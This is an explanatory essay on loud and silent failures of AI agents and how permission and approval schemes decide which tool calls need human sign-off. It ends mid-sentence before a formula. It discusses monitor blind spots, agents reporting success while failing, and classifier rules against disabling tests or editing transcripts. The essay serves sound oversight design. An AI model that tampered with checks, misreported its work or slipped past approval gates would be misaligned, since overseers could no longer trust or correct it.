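# Loud and silent failures as a test for which AI actions need human approval

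## What makes a failure loud or silent

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by calling software tools as well as answering in text. With access to an office's systems, it can query a database, edit records, send email and delete files. Each such request is a tool call. Whoever deploys an agent has to decide which tool calls need a person's approval, and usually decides by how much harm a call could do. The decision could also be based on whether anyone would notice if the call were wrong.

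Suppose an office agent makes two mistakes in a week. On Monday, while tidying a database, it deletes a table that the company's live website still uses. Pages start returning errors within seconds, an alarm goes off, and an engineer restores the table from the previous night's backup. On Tuesday, the agent updates 400 customer records and gives each one a payment term of 60 days instead of the 30 days in the contracts. The database accepts the change because 60 days is a valid payment term. The agent reports the task complete, and nobody has a reason to check the records.

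A loud failure, such as Monday's error, soon produces a signal that someone or something acts on. A silent failure, such as Tuesday's, produces no such signal, so the work appears to have succeeded. Whether a failure is loud or silent is separate from its severity, which is the size of the harm if an action is wrong, and from its reversibility, which is whether, how fully and how easily someone can undo the action's effects. Detectability is how likely people or existing checks are to notice an error, and how soon. The detection delay is the time between the error taking effect and someone noticing it. It is perhaps a minute for the deleted table and perhaps a year for the payment terms, if an auditor happens to compare them with the contracts.

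An action commits when it takes effect. The term comes from databases. *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?* (Gray, 1985) describes a transaction as a group of operations that either all happen or all fail to happen. Until the transaction commits, the system can abort it and undo every operation; afterwards, the effects must survive even a crash. Agents often can't undo their actions this way. An email, for example, commits as soon as it is sent and can't be recalled. Pre-commit approval means that a person must consent before an action commits.

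### Silent to whom

Whether an error is silent depends on the observer, and an agent's work has several, starting with the agent itself. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) deliberately broke agents' tools and recorded whether the agents treated the result as a problem. A timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter each gave the agent an error message. In a fourth fault, the call succeeded but returned a value of the right type with the wrong content, such as a number shifted by 20 to 60 percent. Agents responded to error messages much more reliably than to wrong content. These faults were in what the tools returned, but they can easily lead to errors in what the agent does. For example, an agent that reads a stale payment term can copy it into 400 records without any step looking wrong.

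The agent's own report of success is therefore weak evidence. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) collected cases of failure in agents driven by large language models (LLMs). In every case, the failing component reported itself as working, and wrong output downstream or an outside audit exposed the problem. The paper also claims that no silent failure is instant, because small deviations, each below any alarm threshold, have to add up before anyone can see them. This roughly fits the payment terms, since one odd term in one record would go unnoticed, while 400 of them might shift a quarterly average. But the claim seems too strong as a general law, because a single wrong bank account number is a silent failure from the first write.

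An automatic monitor can register an error without anyone learning of it. In *When Errors Become Narratives*, Wu (2026) studied a personal-assistant agent in continuous use, with more than 4,000 software tests around it, and counted a failure as silent when its error signal never reached a human in a form they could act on. One component of that system dropped into an unfiltered mode for five days and logged the change, but nobody read the log line. In most of Wu's incidents, the automated checks kept passing and the person reading the agent's messages noticed the fault. The passing checks partly reflect how Wu selected the incidents, since each had to include a period when the checks passed despite the fault.

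The approver looks before the commit, while every other observer mostly looks after it. Someone asked to approve deleting a table with a forgettable name may not know that the website reads it, and will then let through an error that becomes very loud a minute later. The same person, shown 400 plausible payment terms, may well let those through too. Pre-commit approval can only use what is visible before the commit, which is a different property from how loud the failure is afterward.

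The largest body of evidence on whether users notice failures comes from chat rather than agents. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) used an AI model to annotate 100,000 English-language ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, and the model found some failure in 63% of them. In 79% of the failed conversations, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. The failure was visible in 12%, and the rest were mixed. When newer models answered a sample of the same prompts, they failed much less often, but the great majority of their failures were still classed as invisible. However, the most common pattern among these invisible failures is a conversation that ends abruptly, and a user who gives up and leaves may well have noticed a failure that the company can't see in its logs.

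Sometimes the first person to notice a failure is an outsider. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes a case in which an outside academic found errors in work that a firm had already published with the help of a GPT-4o tool chain. In another, the news app NewsBreak published an AI-invented account of a murder on Christmas Day, and local police had to debunk it publicly. The paper calls a failure undetected if nobody notices it before it affects later actions or other people. By that standard, even the deleted table would count if a customer saw the broken page before the engineer did. Outsiders are also more likely to report errors that hurt them. Customers who get 60 days to pay instead of 30 have little reason to mention it, but if the agent had shortened their terms, they would have called after the first overdue notice.

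### A test for detectability

Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, turns the idea into a predicate, a yes-or-no test that one can apply to a particular system. Let s be the state the system is in, and let M = {M₁, …, Mₙ} be the measurements that someone has actually deployed, such as uptime checks, error counts and format validators. Each measurement Mᵢ has a normal range Dᵢ, the readings it gives when nothing is wrong. The predicate δ is then:

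δ(s, M) = 1 if Mᵢ(s) lies outside Dᵢ for at least one Mᵢ in M

δ(s, M) = 0 otherwise

A failure is detectable if at least one deployed measurement leaves its normal range. Suppose the office runs an uptime check on its website, a count of database errors, and a validator that rejects malformed payment terms. After the deletion, the uptime check fails, so δ = 1. After the 400 wrong edits, the website is up, the error count is flat and every stored value is valid, so δ = 0. If the office adds a nightly job that compares each stored term with the signed contract, the same edits cause the same harm, but δ = 1. Detectability depends on both the action and the checks around it, so an office can change an action's class by installing a check.

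An additional check helps only if it uses information the existing checks don't. In *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*, Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to flag anomalous runs from records of which agents and tools ran, in what order and for how long. On a stock-market assistant, their best classifier missed 13 of 438 anomalous runs. A second classifier, built on a different principle, missed the same 13 and three more. The missed runs had drifted off course while their step counts and timings stayed in the normal range, so a second classifier using the same data had no additional evidence to flag them.

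Bajaj separates two reasons δ might be 0. Let M* be the set of all measurements that the system's observable signals would support, whether or not anyone has deployed them. Blindness is incidental if δ(s, M) = 0 but δ(s, M*) = 1, which means a known check would reveal the failure but nobody installed it. Bajaj's example is a scanner for personal data that no one configured. Blindness is structural if δ(s, M*) = 0, which means no function of the available signals could tell the failing state from a healthy one. The wrong payment terms are an incidental case as long as the contracts are on file. If a sales manager agreed the terms by telephone and wrote nothing down, the case is structural, because no query could find the error.

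The line between incidental and structural blindness is less sharp than the notation suggests. Bajaj's structural example is a bug in TRL, an open-source library for training language models, where one line computed the wrong ratio while the training loss fell as usual. A contributor found it by comparing the code with another project's published specification. That specification was already public, so one could just as easily count it among the available signals. The distinction still matters for approval. The natural remedy for incidental blindness is to add the missing check, but software cannot help after the fact when the blindness is structural. In that case, a human approver helps only by knowing something the system does not, as the sales manager who was on the telephone would.

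The predicate also leaves out time and whether anyone responds to an abnormal reading, so Wu's unread log line would arguably satisfy it. Bajaj accounts for time in a separate grading of real incidents. A failure is immediate if an alert fires within minutes, delayed if discovery takes hours or days, and silent if an audit, a complaint or a manual review uncovers it weeks or months later. About half of the public incidents she could verify were silent. She grades severity on its own scale, and engineers who study dependable systems have long separated severity and detection in the same way.

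### From fail-stop to gray failure

Those engineers met silent failure long before language models, and their first answer was to build machines that could fail only loudly. Schlichting and Schneider (1983), in *Fail-Stop Processors*, described a processor that halts on any internal failure before the effects become visible. In a companion definition, Schneider, in *Byzantine Generals in Action*, adds that other processors can detect the halt and that a set part of the halted machine's storage survives it. Gray carried the principle into software under the name fail-fast. A fail-fast module checks its inputs, intermediate results and outputs, and if it finds any error it signals failure and stops. (The older literature also has the term "fail-silent", for a component that emits nothing at all once it breaks. That is a virtue, and nearly the reverse of a silent failure as defined above.)

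Fail-fast design works when a broken component either detects its own fault or stops answering. In *Fail Fast Is Failing… Fast!*, Helland describes how cloud computing undermines this. A server running at less than 1% of its normal speed may still respond to health checks while it delays everything that depends on it. Engineers call this a gray failure. It is characterized by differential observability, meaning that the system's users experience problems while its own monitoring reports that it is healthy.

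*Gray failures*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, shows how an average can hide a failure. In its example, three applications share one service, with average response times of 50, 53 and 56 milliseconds, and an alarm goes off if the overall average passes 60. The first application's average then rises from 50 to 70. The service is now 40% slower for that application, which may be enough to break the application, but the alarm stays off because the overall average is only 59.66.

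Agents can also fail by producing false but convincing output, which Wu calls fail-plausible. In one incident, a logging bug saved a web error page into a cache. The language model downstream received the error text instead of news, wrote an industry analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a site that hosts AI models), and sent it to the user as a routine digest. There was no such crisis. Unlike a gray failure, which gives the observer no signal, this one gave the observer a false signal in fluent prose. Stopping on the error would have made the fault loud, but the model had no mechanism to make it stop.

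### The rival rules

The prevailing rule is to require human approval based on how severe a failure could be. AWS advises companies to let agents take low-risk, reversible actions alone, to keep operators informed of medium-risk ones, and to require explicit approval for anything high-risk or irreversible. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) likewise sorts actions by reversibility and by how much damage an error would do. A practical advantage of this rule is that companies can often estimate the worst case from the tool and its target before anything goes wrong.

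According to *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), controls that detect or reverse errors are provably insufficient when a harm is irreversible and larger than the institution is prepared to bear. Such a harm has to be prevented. A payment to a fraudster, for example, may be a loud failure within the hour and still be impossible to recover. The paper describes prevention that is stronger than a click on "approve". Either the agent never holds the permission, or the action goes through a separate path outside the agent, with its own authorisation.

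Approving by detectability would mean letting the agent act without approval wherever an error would soon produce a signal, and having a human review the actions where it would not. Nobody seems to have defended this in print as a complete rule. The argument for it is that approval is one of several chances to catch an error. A loud error will probably be caught later, when an alarm fires, a customer calls or an engineer looks, but if the error is silent, the approver may be the last person to examine the action. The approver's time is therefore more useful on actions that could fail silently. One worry is that whatever hides an error afterwards may also hide it on the approval screen.

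Some rules combine several properties. In *not all humans in the loop are equal*, an essay in the marketing technology newsletter chiefmartec, Scott Brinker proposes weighing uncertainty, consequence and reversibility. He argues that people can supervise an action less closely the easier its mistakes are to detect and undo. This is the closest published rule to one based on detectability, though it treats detection only as part of reversibility. Pairing the two makes sense because people can't undo an error they don't know about, but it can obscure how an error becomes harder to undo while it goes unnoticed. On Tuesday afternoon, anyone who knew about the wrong payment terms could have restored all 400 records in a minute. Three months later, the invoices have gone out and staff have edited the same records, so restoring the old copy would erase their work.

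Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on AI practice, says that the higher the stakes of an agent's actions, the greater the need for monitoring that detects failures as they happen. On this view, the deployer sets how detectable failures are, based on how severe they could be.

Under a severity rule, the office agent needs approval for the deletion but can probably make the 400 edits without it, because each is small and reversible. A detectability rule reverses both decisions, as long as the website has its alarm and nobody has installed the nightly contract check. A combined rule can't be applied until someone decides how to weigh the amount of harm against the length of the detection delay.

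## What current permission schemes sort actions by

Companies that ship agents mostly sort actions by severity, usually together with reversibility. Their schemes differ in who applies these criteria: the tool's author, a second AI model or the company that deploys the agent. Only a few schemes account for whether anyone would notice a mistake.

### Labels on the tool

The simplest scheme labels each tool before any agent uses it. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard in which a server describes its tools to the client, the program that runs the agent. Since 2025, a tool's author has been able to attach four yes-or-no hints (Model Context Protocol, 2026). They cover whether the tool only reads data, whether its changes are destructive or only additive, whether a client can safely repeat a call, and whether the tool deals with outside parties.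 Clients mostly use the hints to decide when to ask the user for confirmation. For example, a client may run a read-only tool immediately but ask before running a destructive one. If the author leaves the hints out, each one defaults to the riskier answer.

No hint indicates whether an error would be visible. A tool that deletes tables is plainly destructive, so the client would ask before Monday's deletion. The tool that edits payment terms is harder to label. A strict author would call it destructive because each edit overwrites an old value, and the user would have to confirm all 400 edits. The user would confirm none if a more relaxed author called the tool harmless. Either way, correct and wrong edits get the same treatment because the hint applies to the whole tool, not to each edit.

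The hints are also reliable only if whoever wrote them was honest. A malicious server can describe a file-deleting tool as read-only, so the standard requires clients to distrust hints unless they come from a trusted server. For anything that needs a guarantee, the project recommends network controls or a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the agent can reach.

A fixed label works badly for a tool whose effects vary from call to call. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, handle this with a middle class. Magentic-UI is a research prototype from Microsoft whose agents browse the web, run code and edit files. Before any action runs, it passes through an "action guard" with two stages:

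1. The developer has given each type of action one of three labels. If the label is "always irreversible", as for uploading a file, the user must approve or reject the action. If it is "never irreversible", as for scrolling a page, the action runs.
2. If the label is "maybe irreversible", as for clicking a button, a separate language model reads the proposed action and decides whether the user has to approve it.

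The middle class exists because some clicks only open a menu, while others place an order. Unlike a label, the judging model can take the particular button into account. But it is meant to identify irreversible or harmful actions, so it would probably classify clicking "Save" on an editable customer form as safe, whatever number the agent had just typed into the form.

### Models that review other models

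In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a second model called the classifier now makes most of the approval decisions that users used to make. Anthropic began making this "auto mode" the default in August 2026, after tests in which the classifier stopped more dangerous commands than human reviewers did. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the classifier targets actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment.

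Anthropic documents a fixed order of checks for every action. The user's own rules to allow, ask about or deny certain actions generally come first. Read-only actions and edits to files in the agent's working directory then run without review, with a few exceptions. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for another approach. Unless a rule requires a prompt, the user gets one only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

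The default block list includes production deployments, database migrations, mass deletion of cloud storage, granting access permissions, and force pushes, which can overwrite the shared history of a codebase. Anthropic calls most of these soft denials, which a user can clear by naming the exact action. Asking the agent to force-push a branch authorises the push, but asking it to "clean up the repo" doesn't. Sending confidential data to outsiders is a hard denial, which no instruction can clear while auto mode is on.

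A few entries on the list protect people's ability to notice errors. The classifier blocks attempts to disable the automated checks on new code, force a security test to pass, or write to the session's own transcript. Any of these could turn a later loud failure into a silent one. These entries are about as close as auto mode comes to sorting actions by detectability, but they apply only to actions that tamper with a check. Auto mode gives no special treatment to an ordinary action that no check covers.

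Anthropic's scale for grading harm in real sessions has the same emphasis. Zero is a fully reversible action in the local workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file. Seven is production-level damage, such as deleting rows from a live database, and ten is irreversible harm to the whole company. The scale combines severity and reversibility in one number. The 400 wrong payment terms would probably score low on the Tuesday and much higher three months later, although the action would be the same.

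OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, sorts actions first by location. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, whatever the sandbox permits runs without review. The agent must request approval to edit files outside its permitted folders, open a blocked network connection, visit a new website, or call a tool whose MCP hints require approval. With auto-review switched on, a second agent answers most of these requests in place of the user. It is supposed to block leaks of private data, searches for credentials, broad or lasting weakening of security, and destructive actions with a significant risk of irreversible damage. OpenAI lists as a limitation that the reviewer sees only requests to cross a boundary. Under such a scheme, the office agent's customer records would presumably lie inside the boundary, since editing them is its job, so the reviewer would never see the 400 edits.

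Both products come from software development, where letting routine edits through is fairly safe. Version control keeps the earlier copies, and many teams test and review changes before release. An office database may have neither protection.

### Tiers and legal duties

AWS has three tiers (act alone, notify an operator, wait for approval) and lets the company that deploys the agent decide which actions go in each. The company writes the tiers as machine-readable policies, which a gateway enforces before the agent can execute anything. An automated filter first removes requests that break policy, so human reviewers mostly see ambiguous ones. Each request should come with the agent's reasoning, an impact assessment and the history of the task. If nobody answers in time, the request should pass to a second reviewer or fall back to a safe default.

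The "notify" tier relies on detection more than its definition suggests. An operator who receives the message "400 customer records updated" knows that the action happened but cannot tell whether the new terms are right. Notification makes an unexpected action loud, but it does little to reveal a wrong value in an expected one.

Partnership on AI considers affordances as well as stakes and reversibility. Affordances are what an agent's architecture enables it to do, such as remembering earlier sessions or choosing and chaining tools for itself. They are closely related to detectability, because failures are more likely to be subtle or cascading as affordances grow. But affordances, like stakes, only determine how robust the monitoring should be, and a person gets involved when the monitoring escalates something. Partnership on AI's examples of irreversible actions include overwriting or deleting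 data, sending messages and starting financial transactions. Tuesday's edits count as irreversible by that list, even though anyone with the old copy could have undone them that afternoon.

The EU's AI Act sorts whole AI systems by risk, rather than single actions. Its high-risk class includes systems used in employment, education and credit assessment, and Article 14 requires human oversight of them. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) quotes the article's stated aim, which is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both in intended use and in foreseeable misuse. This is a severity criterion, and an agent that screens job applicants would fall under it, but one that edits payment terms probably would not.

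The duty doesn't apply yet. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed it, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Leaseurope, a trade body for the leasing industry, lists the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products.

### Schemes that include detection

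Kandikatla and Radeljić propose matching oversight to risk, and they explicitly include detectability in their assessment of risk. They rate an AI system on its influence, meaning how much weight its output carries in a decision, and on the consequence of a wrong decision. The consequence rating is supposed to combine the severity of the harm, its probability, and how detectable the error is before it does damage. A grid of the two ratings gives a risk level. At the highest level, a person makes the decision and the AI system only supports it. At medium and medium-high levels, a person validates each output before anyone acts on it. Below that, the system runs under supervision.

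The grid then has no separate place for detectability, and none of the three worked examples rates it. Automated loan decisions get a "high" for consequence because errors could bring financial losses, regulatory penalties and reputational damage. Patient scheduling gets a "low" because errors are merely inconvenient. Rating these two by detectability would probably have put them in the same order, because a bank rarely learns that an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan, whereas a patient with the wrong appointment complains. But the examples don't show what the framework recommends for a minor error that is hard to notice, which is the case that matters for the payment terms.

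Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives detection a real part in the decision. The setting is software security, where AI models now write code, defend it and attack it to find flaws. Five properties decide how much autonomy an action may have:

- Consequence is the severity of the harm if the action is wrong.
- Reversibility is whether, and how quickly, someone can undo it.
- Time-criticality is high when the decision can't wait for a competent person to review it.
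- Verifiability is whether a check exists for the property at stake that is independent of the model taking the action.
- Adversarial exposure is whether an attacker could shape the action's inputs, or whether the action touches the models and checks themselves.

Verifiability needs the word "independent" because models trained on similar data tend to overlook the same flaws. Ghanem measures independence with a coincident-failure ratio:

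ρ = P(escape) / (P(emit) × P(miss))

Here P(emit) is the share of the acting model's outputs that contain a flaw, P(miss) is the share of independently planted flaws that the checker misses, and P(escape) is the share of all outputs that are flawed and get past the checker. Suppose an agent makes an error in 10% of records and the checker misses 20% of planted errors. If the two fail independently, 2% of records should end up wrong and unflagged. If 6% do, then ρ = 6% / 2% = 3, and the checker is missing 60% of the agent's own errors. A learned checker needs ρ acceptably close to 1 to count towards verifiability. Fixed-rule checks, such as a comparison with a signed contract, score highest on verifiability.

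The full assignment rule is as follows. A lower level, L0, covers work that a person does by hand, and it has no conditions.

| Highest level allowed | What happens | Conditions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| L4, full autonomy | The action runs, and people hear about it afterwards or not at all | Fast automatic undo, low consequence, high verifiability and low adversarial exposure | Testing a program with random inputs in isolation |
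| L3, bounded autonomy | The action runs within limits that a person set in advance; a person can veto it and audits a sample | Too little time for human review, plus high reversibility or high verifiability; or all but one of the L4 conditions | Blocking a source of network traffic, with automatic expiry |
| L2, approved autonomy | A person approves each action, after forming a judgement without seeing the machine's recommendation | High consequence or low reversibility, and enough time for informed review | Merging code that affects authentication |
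| L1, advisory | The machine proposes; a person decides and acts | Low verifiability, plus high consequence or high adversarial exposure | Interpreting odd readings when an attacker may have shaped the model of "normal" |
| Always human | A person decides | Changing requirements or limits, accepting remaining risk, retraining or replacing a model, disabling a control, signing off an incident | |

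A single wrong payment term does little harm, staff can restore it quickly at first, and attackers have little influence over it. Under this rule, the edit qualifies for L4 if it can be reliably checked against the contracts and undone automatically. If the sales manager agreed the terms by telephone, verifiability is low, so one L4 condition fails and the edit drops to L3, where a person audits a sample. It never reaches L2, because low verifiability alone doesn't require human approval. When low verifiability is combined with high consequence or adversarial exposure, a person must both make the decision and take the action, which is stricter than approval.

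Ghanem's rule can place the same action at two levels. A high-consequence action that is otherwise safe meets all but one of the L4 conditions, so it qualifies for L3, but it also qualifies for L2 if there is time for review. The rule itself gives no order of precedence. Whether the independent check actually runs also matters, since in Bajaj's incidental blindness nobody has installed it. Ghanem calls reversibility the most important of the five because it "converts an error into a cost", but that seems right only if someone finds the error while the undo still works.

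Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, went the other way and removed detection from their criteria. They adapted failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method that scores severity, occurrence and detection. They kept severity and probability but replaced detection with exposure, which covers how widely a failure spreads and how long its effects last. Their triage sorts findings after a run, when a monitor has by definition detected each one, so a detection score would add little. (Duration does bring back part of the detection delay, since an unnoticed error goes on having effects.)

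The researchers tested the method on 220 runs of an early-stage audit system with known defects. Fixed rules sent 10,210 marginal findings to automated tracking and 243 critical ones to human investigators, which cut the human workload about 43-fold. But the triage could only rank what the monitors had found. The monitors couldn't distinguish documents with planted errors from clean ones, because defects in how the system's parts fitted together hid the difference.

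The schemes compare as follows:

| Scheme | Criteria | Tiers or outcomes | Does detectability count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol hints | Read-only, destructive, repeatable, outside reach | The client decides, usually run or confirm | No |
| Magentic-UI, from Mozannar and colleagues | Irreversibility and potential harm | Run, let a model judge, or ask the user | No |
| Claude Code's auto mode, from Anthropic | Irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the environment | Run, or send to the classifier; prompt after repeated blocks | Only in rules that protect tests and records |
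| Codex's auto-review, from OpenAI | Crossing the sandbox boundary, then the risk of damage or leaks | Run inside the boundary, or send to a reviewing agent | No |
| AWS guidance | Impact and reversibility | Autonomous, notify, approve | No |
| Partnership on AI | Stakes, reversibility, affordances | Stronger or weaker failure detection | As the result of sorting |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Risk to health, safety or fundamental rights | Human oversight of high-risk systems | Not as a sorting criterion |
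| Kandikatla and Radeljić | Influence and consequence | Person decides, validates or supervises | Named but not rated in the examples |
| Ghanem | Consequence, reversibility, time-criticality, verifiability, adversarial exposure | L0 to L4, plus decisions always left to people | Yes, as verifiability |
| Boston and colleagues | Severity, probability, exposure | Four severity levels, after the run | No |

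### Why designers prefer severity and reversibility

*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) treats reversibility as a property of the action itself, which depends on what the tool does and how hard a rollback would be in practice. Human approval doesn't change an action's reversibility. The paper separates writes that are easy to undo, such as drafts and editable fields, from commits, such as payments, final submissions and updates to authoritative records. Developers know roughly the worst their tool can do, so they can assign these classes when it ships, before anyone has made a mistake with it, and every company that installs the tool can reuse them.

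Nobody is in that position for detectability, because in Bajaj's predicate it depends on which measurements are deployed as well as on the state of the system. The developer of a database tool doesn't know whether a customer runs a nightly contract check. Those checks can also change while the tool stays the same, for example when an engineer mutes a noisy alarm or the only clerk who knew the contracts retires. Ghanem wants ρ measured again after every change of model, vendor or fine-tuning in either role. For an agent whose underlying model changes every few months, that means repeating the measurement just as often.

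Detectability is also hard to estimate. A developer can work out a worst case by reasoning, but a company's record of past errors contains only the ones somebody noticed, so relying on it would make errors look easier to detect than they are. A fair estimate requires planting errors on purpose and counting how many are found.

Defaults are also a problem. MCP can use worst-case defaults for an unlabelled tool because an honest author can easily declare a tool read-only. The equivalent default for detectability would be to treat every write as silent until somebody showed which check would catch an error in it. In an office with few checks, the agent would have to ask for approval for nearly every write at first, which would make it much less useful.

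These are good practical reasons, but they support sorting by reversibility less than the labels suggest. A payment term is both an editable field and part of an authoritative record, so it fits both classes that Safin and Balta keep separate. Some schemes already use more than the label. If a command could discard unsaved code changes, Claude Code first checks whether there are any and shows the classifier the result. The Model Context Protocol project accepts that a tool's risk depends on which other tools the agent has in the same session. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally for deciding on each tool call as it happens, instead of granting broad trust at the start.

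A scheme that looks up the state of a repository at the moment of the call could also look up whether a check covers the field the agent is about to change. The agenda of the working group on MCP hints includes whether clients should evaluate some hints at runtime. Claude Code already lets a company describe in ordinary prose which of its systems count as production and which data is sensitive. The company could describe a check the same way, for example by stating that a nightly job compares payment terms with contracts, but someone would have to delete that statement as soon as the job stopped running.

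## When approval before execution is worth its cost

Each approval takes a reviewer's time and delays the agent, usually for an action that was already correct. Whether approval is worthwhile depends on how much loss the review prevents on average. One can work this out with a short rule that includes both how severe a failure is and how long it takes to detect.

### Building the rule

Suppose the agent submits an action, such as the change to 400 payment terms, as a single request, and let p be the probability that the action is wrong. A wrong action causes an immediate, irreversible loss L, plus a further loss r for each of the T days until someone discovers the error. The total loss from a wrong action is L + rT, so the expected loss from letting the agent act without review is p × (L + rT).

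A reviewer prevents only part of this. Let h be the catch rate, the share of wrong actions that the reviewer stops, and let c be the cost of one review. Approval pays when:

p × h × (L + rT) > c

Reversibility determines how much of the harm belongs in L, and detectability determines T. The formula assumes that harm builds up at a steady rate and stops on discovery, which is often false. For example, someone who notices within 30 days that a file was deleted can restore it from the recycle bin, but after that it may be gone for good. In such cases, one can replace L + rT with the loss expected at the actual delay, and the rest of the rule stays the same.

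A review costs more than the reviewer's time, c, because reviewers also refuse some correct actions. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers approved or denied actions proposed by an agent. The median decision took between 16 and 39 seconds, depending on how much the approval screen showed. At $60 an hour, 39 seconds costs 65 cents. The volunteers also refused between 8% and 14% of the harmless requests. If a reviewer refuses a share f of correct actions and each refusal costs d, the right-hand side becomes c + (1 − p) × f × d. With p = 2%, f = 10% and d = $50, wrongful refusals add an average of $4.90 to the cost of each review.

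### Two invented cases

The following numbers are invented. Let c = $20 cover everything, which is roughly 20 minutes of work at $60 an hour.

In the first case, the agent is about to delete a database table, and this time there is no backup. The chance of error is p = 0.1%, the reviewer catches half of wrong deletions (h = 0.5), and a wrong deletion destroys data worth L = $200,000. All the harm happens at once, so r = 0. Without review, the expected loss is $200 per deletion. Approval prevents $100 of that loss and costs $20.

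The delay T has no effect on this result because nobody could recover the data even if an alarm went off within a minute. A rule based only on detectability would let the agent go ahead because the failure is loud, and the office would lose an average of $80 per deletion compared with requiring approval.

In the second case, the agent wants to update the payment terms. Here p = 2%, L = 0, r = $100 and T = 60, so a wrong update costs $6,000 and the expected loss is $120. A reviewer who only looks over the numbers, which seem plausible, might catch a tenth of wrong updates. That prevents $12 of the expected loss, less than the review costs. A reviewer who opens the contracts might catch 60%, which prevents $72. Approval breaks even at a catch rate of about 17%, so the decision depends on how well reviewers catch errors, which researchers have measured.

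Now suppose the office can run an automatic check that costs $1 per update and finds every such error within a day. A wrong update then costs $100 instead of $6,000, and the expected loss per update falls from $120 to $2. After subtracting the cost of the check, the office saves $117 per update. Even a perfect reviewer, who would prevent the full $120 loss at a cost of $20, would save only $100.

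| Action and control | Expected loss with no control | Loss prevented | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, approval with h = 0.5 | $200 | $100 | $20 | $80 |
| Deletion, check within a day | $200 | $0 | $1 | −$1 |
| Update, approval with h = 0.1 | $120 | $12 | $20 | −$8 |
| Update, approval with h = 0.6 | $120 | $72 | $20 | $52 |
| Update, check within a day | $120 | $118 | $1 | $117 |

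So the detection delay matters only where harm accumulates over time, and there early detection can be better than approval. Once the check is running, reviewing the update can prevent at most $2 of harm, so approval costs more than it saves at any catch rate. Some silent errors don't matter, however long they last. If an agent misfiles a note that nobody will ever need, for example, L and r are both about zero.

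The $12 case somewhat understates the value of quick reviews, because it assumes a review costs $20. A ten-second glance costs about 17 cents, so even a 10% catch rate easily justifies it. But an office that reasons this way will ask for many glances, and approval fatigue, the decline in a reviewer's attention as requests accumulate, will lower h for all of them, including the deletions. The value of c should include that effect, but it is hard to estimate.

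### Deming's all-or-none rule

Factories have long faced the same choice with the parts they buy. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains a rule from the statistician W. Edwards Deming's book *Out of the Crisis*. Let p be the average fraction of parts that are defective, k₁ the cost of inspecting one part, and k₂ the cost of repairing a finished product that contains a defective part. The factory should inspect every part if p is greater than k₁/k₂ and none if p is smaller.

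In one of Deming's examples, a television maker pays $0.30 to test a circuit and $30 to repair a set with a bad one. Testing every circuit saves money only if more than 1% are defective, and only 0.015% were. The company tested them all anyway, wasting nearly $18 on each 60-circuit television. In another example, a department store pays $0.25 to check a transaction and $500 to correct a mistake later. Checking every transaction saves money if more than 0.05% are wrong. Since 0.1% are wrong, the store should check them all.

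It may seem odd that the best policy is never to inspect, say, a third of the parts. Suppose the factory inspects a share s of them. Leaving aside the cost of replacement parts, which is the same either way, the average cost per part is:

s × k₁ + (1 − s) × p × k₂

This is a straight line in s, so it is lowest at s = 0 or s = 1, except at break-even, where every s costs the same. The same argument applies to approvals if all actions in a class have the same error rate, catch rate, loss and review cost. With a perfect reviewer, the approval rule is Deming's rule with k₁ = c and k₂ = L + rT. An imperfect reviewer raises the break-even error rate from c / (L + rT) to c / (h × (L + rT)).

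The analogy does not cover silent failures, though. Deming assumes that the factory tests every finished product and that a defective part always makes the product fail the test. Every defect that gets past the first inspection is therefore loud, and k₂ is just the cost of repair. The office has no final test for payment terms, so k₂ keeps growing until somebody happens to check them.

The rule also assumes a process in statistical control, where the defect rate varies only randomly around a stable level. Deming (1975) argues in *On Some Statistical Aids Toward Economic Production* that a manufacturer can't rationally predict its costs without such control, and that manufacturing processes don't reach it naturally. So "no inspection" still means inspecting enough to know that the process is stable. An agent is harder to keep stable than a supplier of circuits, because a new model or a changed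 tool can alter the defect rate overnight.

Deming hoped that factories would improve their processes until they could stop inspecting everything. *The Deming Inspection Criterion for Choosing Zero or 100 Percent Inspection* (Papadakis, 1985) examines several manufacturing cases in which full inspection saved money, as Deming's rule predicted. In several of them, the process didn't improve enough over a long period, so full inspection remained necessary indefinitely. Companies that treat human approval of AI actions as a temporary stage before autonomy may also find that they continue to need it.

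### When to check during a long task

In a task with many steps, an early mistake can spoil everything that follows, so it matters when a person checks as well as whether they do. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a decision-theoretic model of how often an agent should ask for confirmation.

They began by watching eight people supervise agents on tasks such as booking travel and processing invoices. When the final result looked wrong, participants usually went back to the beginning and inspected the steps one by one until they found the first error. They then told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid the rest. The model adds up the time for confirmation, diagnosis, correction and redoing. Suppose the user has confirmed everything up to step i, and the next check comes after step j. The expected time to finish the task correctly is:

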